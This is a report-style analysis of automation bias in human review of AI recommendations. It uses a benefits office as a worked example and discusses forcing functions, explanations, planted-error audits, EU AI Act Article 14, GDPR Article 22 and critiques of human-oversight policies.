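In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to the plans that AI systems present before carrying out a task. They gave 214 people five plans with matching drafts, and planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People missed the fewest errors with the assumption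 questions and the most with the what-if questions. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no extra questions.

The study's second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, may have counted mistakes where the text says accuracy. As published, it gives people with the assumption questions less than half the odds of an accurate answer, compared with people who had no questions. It also reverses the order of all four groups and makes the plans with errors look easier to judge than the plans without, contrary to the raw results. If the model did count mistakes, the assumption questions more than halved the odds of a mistake, and the paper's favourable conclusion is better supported than its text suggests.

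### When explanations help

An explanation reduces deference if it makes the AI's answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people rely less on wrong suggestions when the explanation is easy to understand.

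If the software shows the benefits clerk "income in March was 2,150 euros" with a link to the line on the payslip, a five-minute check might take twenty seconds. If it shows "the claimant's income pattern is inconsistent with eligibility", the check would still take five minutes, and the recommendation might seem more trustworthy. In the checking rule, the link lowers *c*, while the vague sentence lowers the clerk's estimate of *p* without evidence that the software has improved.

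People can take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Who Does What?* cites a finding that explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In a randomised experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, clinicians diagnosed less accurately when they used a systematically biased model, and explanations did not fully offset the loss of accuracy.

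Changing the form of the advice may work better than adding reasons to it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts whether to call medical help or the police for people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system only attached a descriptive flag to the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

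A flag takes no longer to read than a recommendation. In the benefits office, the screen could show "one payment in March is unusually large" instead of "refuse". But the participants in this experiment had no bias of their own for the AI to correct. Where people decide badly alone, replacing recommendations with flags that leave their decisions unchanged would also remove the benefit of good advice.

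### Training and planted errors

Training people to resist their own biases has had mixed results, even without AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors in written cases after learning about common errors in thinking. In another study, training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors in computer-based cases.

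Practice with a system that sometimes fails is more specific training than a lecture on bias. The sepsis paper recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice but does not test them. Such practice may help for a short time, since the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* caught more hidden defects just after an obvious failure. An office might therefore need to repeat the exercise regularly.

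Airport screeners get practice at spotting weapons while they work. Software adds the image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards tells the screener whether they caught it. A benefits office could train its staff the same way by inserting wrong recommendations into real cases, as long as someone corrected them before any letters went out.

In the worked example, a clerk stops checking when a backlog raises the cost of a check to 4, because a check is worth only 3. Suppose the office then plants errors in another 5% of files and treats missing one as seriously as missing a real error. About one file in ten is now wrong, so a check is worth 6 and the clerk has a reason to resume. The planted errors also give the clerk regular evidence about *p*, which unread files cannot provide.

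Frequent AI errors may not be enough to keep people judging for themselves unless they learn what they missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which nearly a third of the test suggestions were wrong, yet radiologists still followed many of them.

### What survives a busy hour

A 30-second wait on each of forty files would take 20 minutes of the clerk's hour. Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation would add about nine minutes if each file took 14 extra seconds, as each puzzle did in Swaroop and colleagues' timed experiment. People in that experiment followed less bad advice when they answered first, but their accuracy did not clearly improve. If the office adopted either measure and kept the forty-file target, the extra time would have to come out of the checking the measure was meant to encourage.

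Flags and links to evidence are more promising because they do not add a step to every file, but they still need testing under deadlines. *To Trust or to Think* suggests another option, which is to force a check only where it is most likely to matter. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the software gets 1% of the 980 routine claims wrong and 30% of the 20 unusual ones. A compulsory five-minute check on each unusual claim would take 100 minutes and cover six errors. Checking 20 claims chosen at random would take just as long and cover about 0.3 errors on average.

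This works only if the office can recognise the risky files in advance. It also implies that the other 980 are safe, so clerks may stop looking at them. The office would still need a small random sample to find new kinds of error.

### Changing the job instead of the screen

Organisations could also change the conditions that make deference attractive. Nobody appears to have tested any of the measures in this table as a remedy for deference in a working office, so the evidence for them is indirect.

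| Untested measure | Nearest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effort for accepting and rejecting | People corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort | Staff may paste in the same reason every time |
| Minimum time per case | A 30-second wait was one of the forcing designs that reduced reliance on wrong advice | People can wait without reading |
| Caseload limit | Timers increased acceptance of bad advice in one experiment | Needs more staff |
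| Rotation and breaks | Attention to an uneventful display fades within about half an hour | A rested clerk may still have too many files |
| Regular unaided practice | Studies of colonoscopy disagree about whether AI reduces skill | Preserves ability but not the habit of using it |

Requiring equal effort to accept or reject a recommendation would mean ending arrangements like the one reported for IPIC, where officials must explain rejections but not acceptances. The change would take few resources, and the office could try it in half of its teams.

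A minimum time per file may not make clerks judge for themselves. In the experiment with meals, people waited *before* they saw the advice, so they had a reason to work out their own answer. A clerk who already sees "refuse" on the screen could spend the compulsory minutes on another task. A clerk also couldn't handle forty files an hour with a five-minute minimum, because they would take 200 minutes. A limit of twelve files an hour would give clerks time to read everything, but the office would need ten clerks instead of three.

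*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes that people regularly work without AI, as pilots practice flying without autopilot. One unaided eight-hour day a month could keep *d* from falling, but it would reduce a clerk's output that day from 320 files to 96.

Mitchell and colleagues offer a much longer list of protocols for people who supervise AI agents. An agent could finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review, so that the person sees how its actions fit together. Software could do the checks that need no human judgement. The organisation could plant errors and give anyone who misses them a break, a change of task or more training. It could also ensure that people who approve an agent's work do not benefit from approving it.

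The list draws on earlier research, but the paper tests none of the protocols. Two of its ideas for monitoring reviewers are new. One is to track whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Clerks would then have a reason to try to score well on the measure, perhaps by opening every payslip for a few seconds.

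They also argue that breaks, rotation and audits keep working after a person's judgement has begun to fail, because these measures don't depend on that person noticing the problem. This is an advantage over a prompt that asks a tired reviewer to reflect, but the measures still depend on a manager who will take someone off the queue when it is long.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of this, but does not yet. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, including software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware"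 of automation bias, which the article defines as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

In December 2026 these duties are still in the future. A 2026 amendment to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, set new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, education and asylum.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.
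- **2 August 2030** as the final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones.

A benefits office that installed its software in 2026 and left the design unchanged would therefore have until August 2030 to comply. A private company's older system would not be subject to these rules until its design changed significantly. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to a European army's equivalent of Maven.

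The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. Companies that follow such standards are presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The duty concerning automation bias is also narrow. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it requires awareness and falls on providers, whereas the organisation using the system controls many causes of the bias, such as workload. That organisation must assign competent people to oversight, but Article 14 sets no minimum time per case or limit on caseload. A provider could add a warning about automation bias to the clerk's screen while the manager kept the forty-file target.

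Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat the duty as only requiring them to notify users, and argue that courts and regulators should interpret it as requiring measures that work. Kupfer and colleagues' experiment supports this concern, since its error warning did not clearly improve people's choices.

The opposite risk is that a provider worried about liability could make its system express so much doubt that people reject good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may implicitly accept some human error of this kind rather than let decision-making power shift to machines. Accuracy figures cannot settle whether that is right, because it would be a choice about who should decide.

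Article 14 contains one stricter rule, for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Separate verification matters because working in pairs did not detectably help the students in Skitka's follow-up experiment.

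### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. According to the World Economic Forum article, regulators do not accept a token review, such as a clerk's signature, as enough to take a decision outside that rule. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

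The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described the method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

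The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's final step counted, applicants would lose protection, because the lender would not know how the score was produced and the agency would not have to explain it to applicants under Article 22.

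In this report's terms, the court looked beyond the formal decision to the effective one. But the ruling does not ban scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions when a contract requires them, when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. That right achieves little if the official who intervenes also defers to the score.

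The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. It is also uncertain how the ruling applies inside a single benefits office, because SCHUFA's score passed from one company to another. In such an office, the more direct question would be whether the clerk's involvement is meaningful.

### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which, according to the evidence, people cannot do reliably. Green argued that these policies can do harm by making faulty or controversial systems seem acceptable, because an official appears to be in charge. They also let agencies and suppliers blame that official when something goes wrong.

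If Green is right, a weak safeguard can be worse than none. Suppose benefits software wrongly refuses 5% of claims, and a ministry would not let it run unsupervised. The ministry approves the software because clerks will review each recommendation, but it gives them only ninety seconds per file, so they catch few of the errors. The ministry is then using a system it would otherwise have rejected, with most of the errors uncorrected. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly objects that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

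Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

People can sometimes oversee algorithms, as the call staff in Allegheny County did. Green's evidence therefore gives stronger reason not to assume that oversight works than to conclude that it can't. His proposal would still let an agency rely on human reviewers if it had good evidence that their oversight works.

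Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, but looks for a solution in training, testing and military doctrine. Kahn adds that direct control is sometimes undesirable. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer controls the aircraft more safely than they would. The pilots monitor the launch and remain responsible. This approach depends on extensive testing under well-understood conditions, and a benefits office cannot assume such conditions when laws and claimants' circumstances change.

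Mitchell and colleagues defend oversight during use because AI agents can take too many possible sequences of actions for anyone to test them all beforehand, so approval before deployment cannot replace supervision afterwards. Green's reviewers could also defer. A committee with an afternoon to read a supplier's 300-page assessment is in much the same position as the clerk. Public review may expose more of the assumptions, but it does not guarantee that anyone will check them.

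The disagreement is partly about whether an agency must have evidence that its reviewer catches errors. Under many existing policies, an agency can comply just by appointing a reviewer, but Green would require that evidence first. A planted-error audit could supply it.

### An audit with 50 planted errors

Suppose the benefits office audits 1,000 files. It plants wrong recommendations that resemble the software's real errors in 50 of them and leaves the other 950 alone. Clerks catch 20 of the planted errors and confirm the other 30.

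The catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. So when the software was wrong, its mistake went through more often than the clerk caught it. If the software also makes mistakes in 5% of the ordinary files, those files contain about 48 real errors, and about 29 would get through at the same catch rate.

The clerks caught 20 of the 50 errors, but they may have checked more than 40% of the files. If a careful check finds only 60% of errors, they would have had to check about two-thirds of the files to catch that many. Logs of opened payslips could help distinguish poor checking from no checking.

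Deference may not have caused all 30 misses. To estimate its effect, the office should give the same 50 files, without recommendations, to comparable clerks who have not seen them. If those clerks decide 35 correctly, the wrong recommendations reduced correct decisions from 35 to 20. The other 15 mistakes would probably have happened anyway, and better training or clearer documents might do more to prevent them than a warning about automation bias.

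The office also has to examine overrides in the 950 ordinary files. Suppose clerks changed 40 of those recommendations, and a careful review finds that 19 changes corrected errors and 21 introduced new ones. The clerks would have caught two in five of the software's errors but still left the ordinary files slightly less accurate than the software alone. Their review would still provide some protection against a sudden fault, but the office could not claim that it improved everyday accuracy.

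An average catch rate can hide two very different groups. If ten clerks each receive five planted errors and 40 percent of the errors are caught, four clerks may have caught all of theirs and the other six none. The office should then find out what those six did differently. It should also ask them in confidence whether they noticed the errors, because a clerk who saw an error but felt obliged to follow the AI's recommendation leaves the same record as one who trusted the recommendation and missed the error.

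Planting 50 errors in 1,000 files also roughly doubles the error rate, which may make clerks more alert than usual. To measure ordinary behaviour, the office should spread the errors over several thousand files. To keep clerks alert, it should plant errors often and report the results promptly.

The office could repeat the audit after introducing a remedy, such as a lower caseload, but 50 planted errors would reliably detect only a very large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%, it would need about 100 planted errors in each round. It would also need a comparison group to rule out other changes in the office as the cause.
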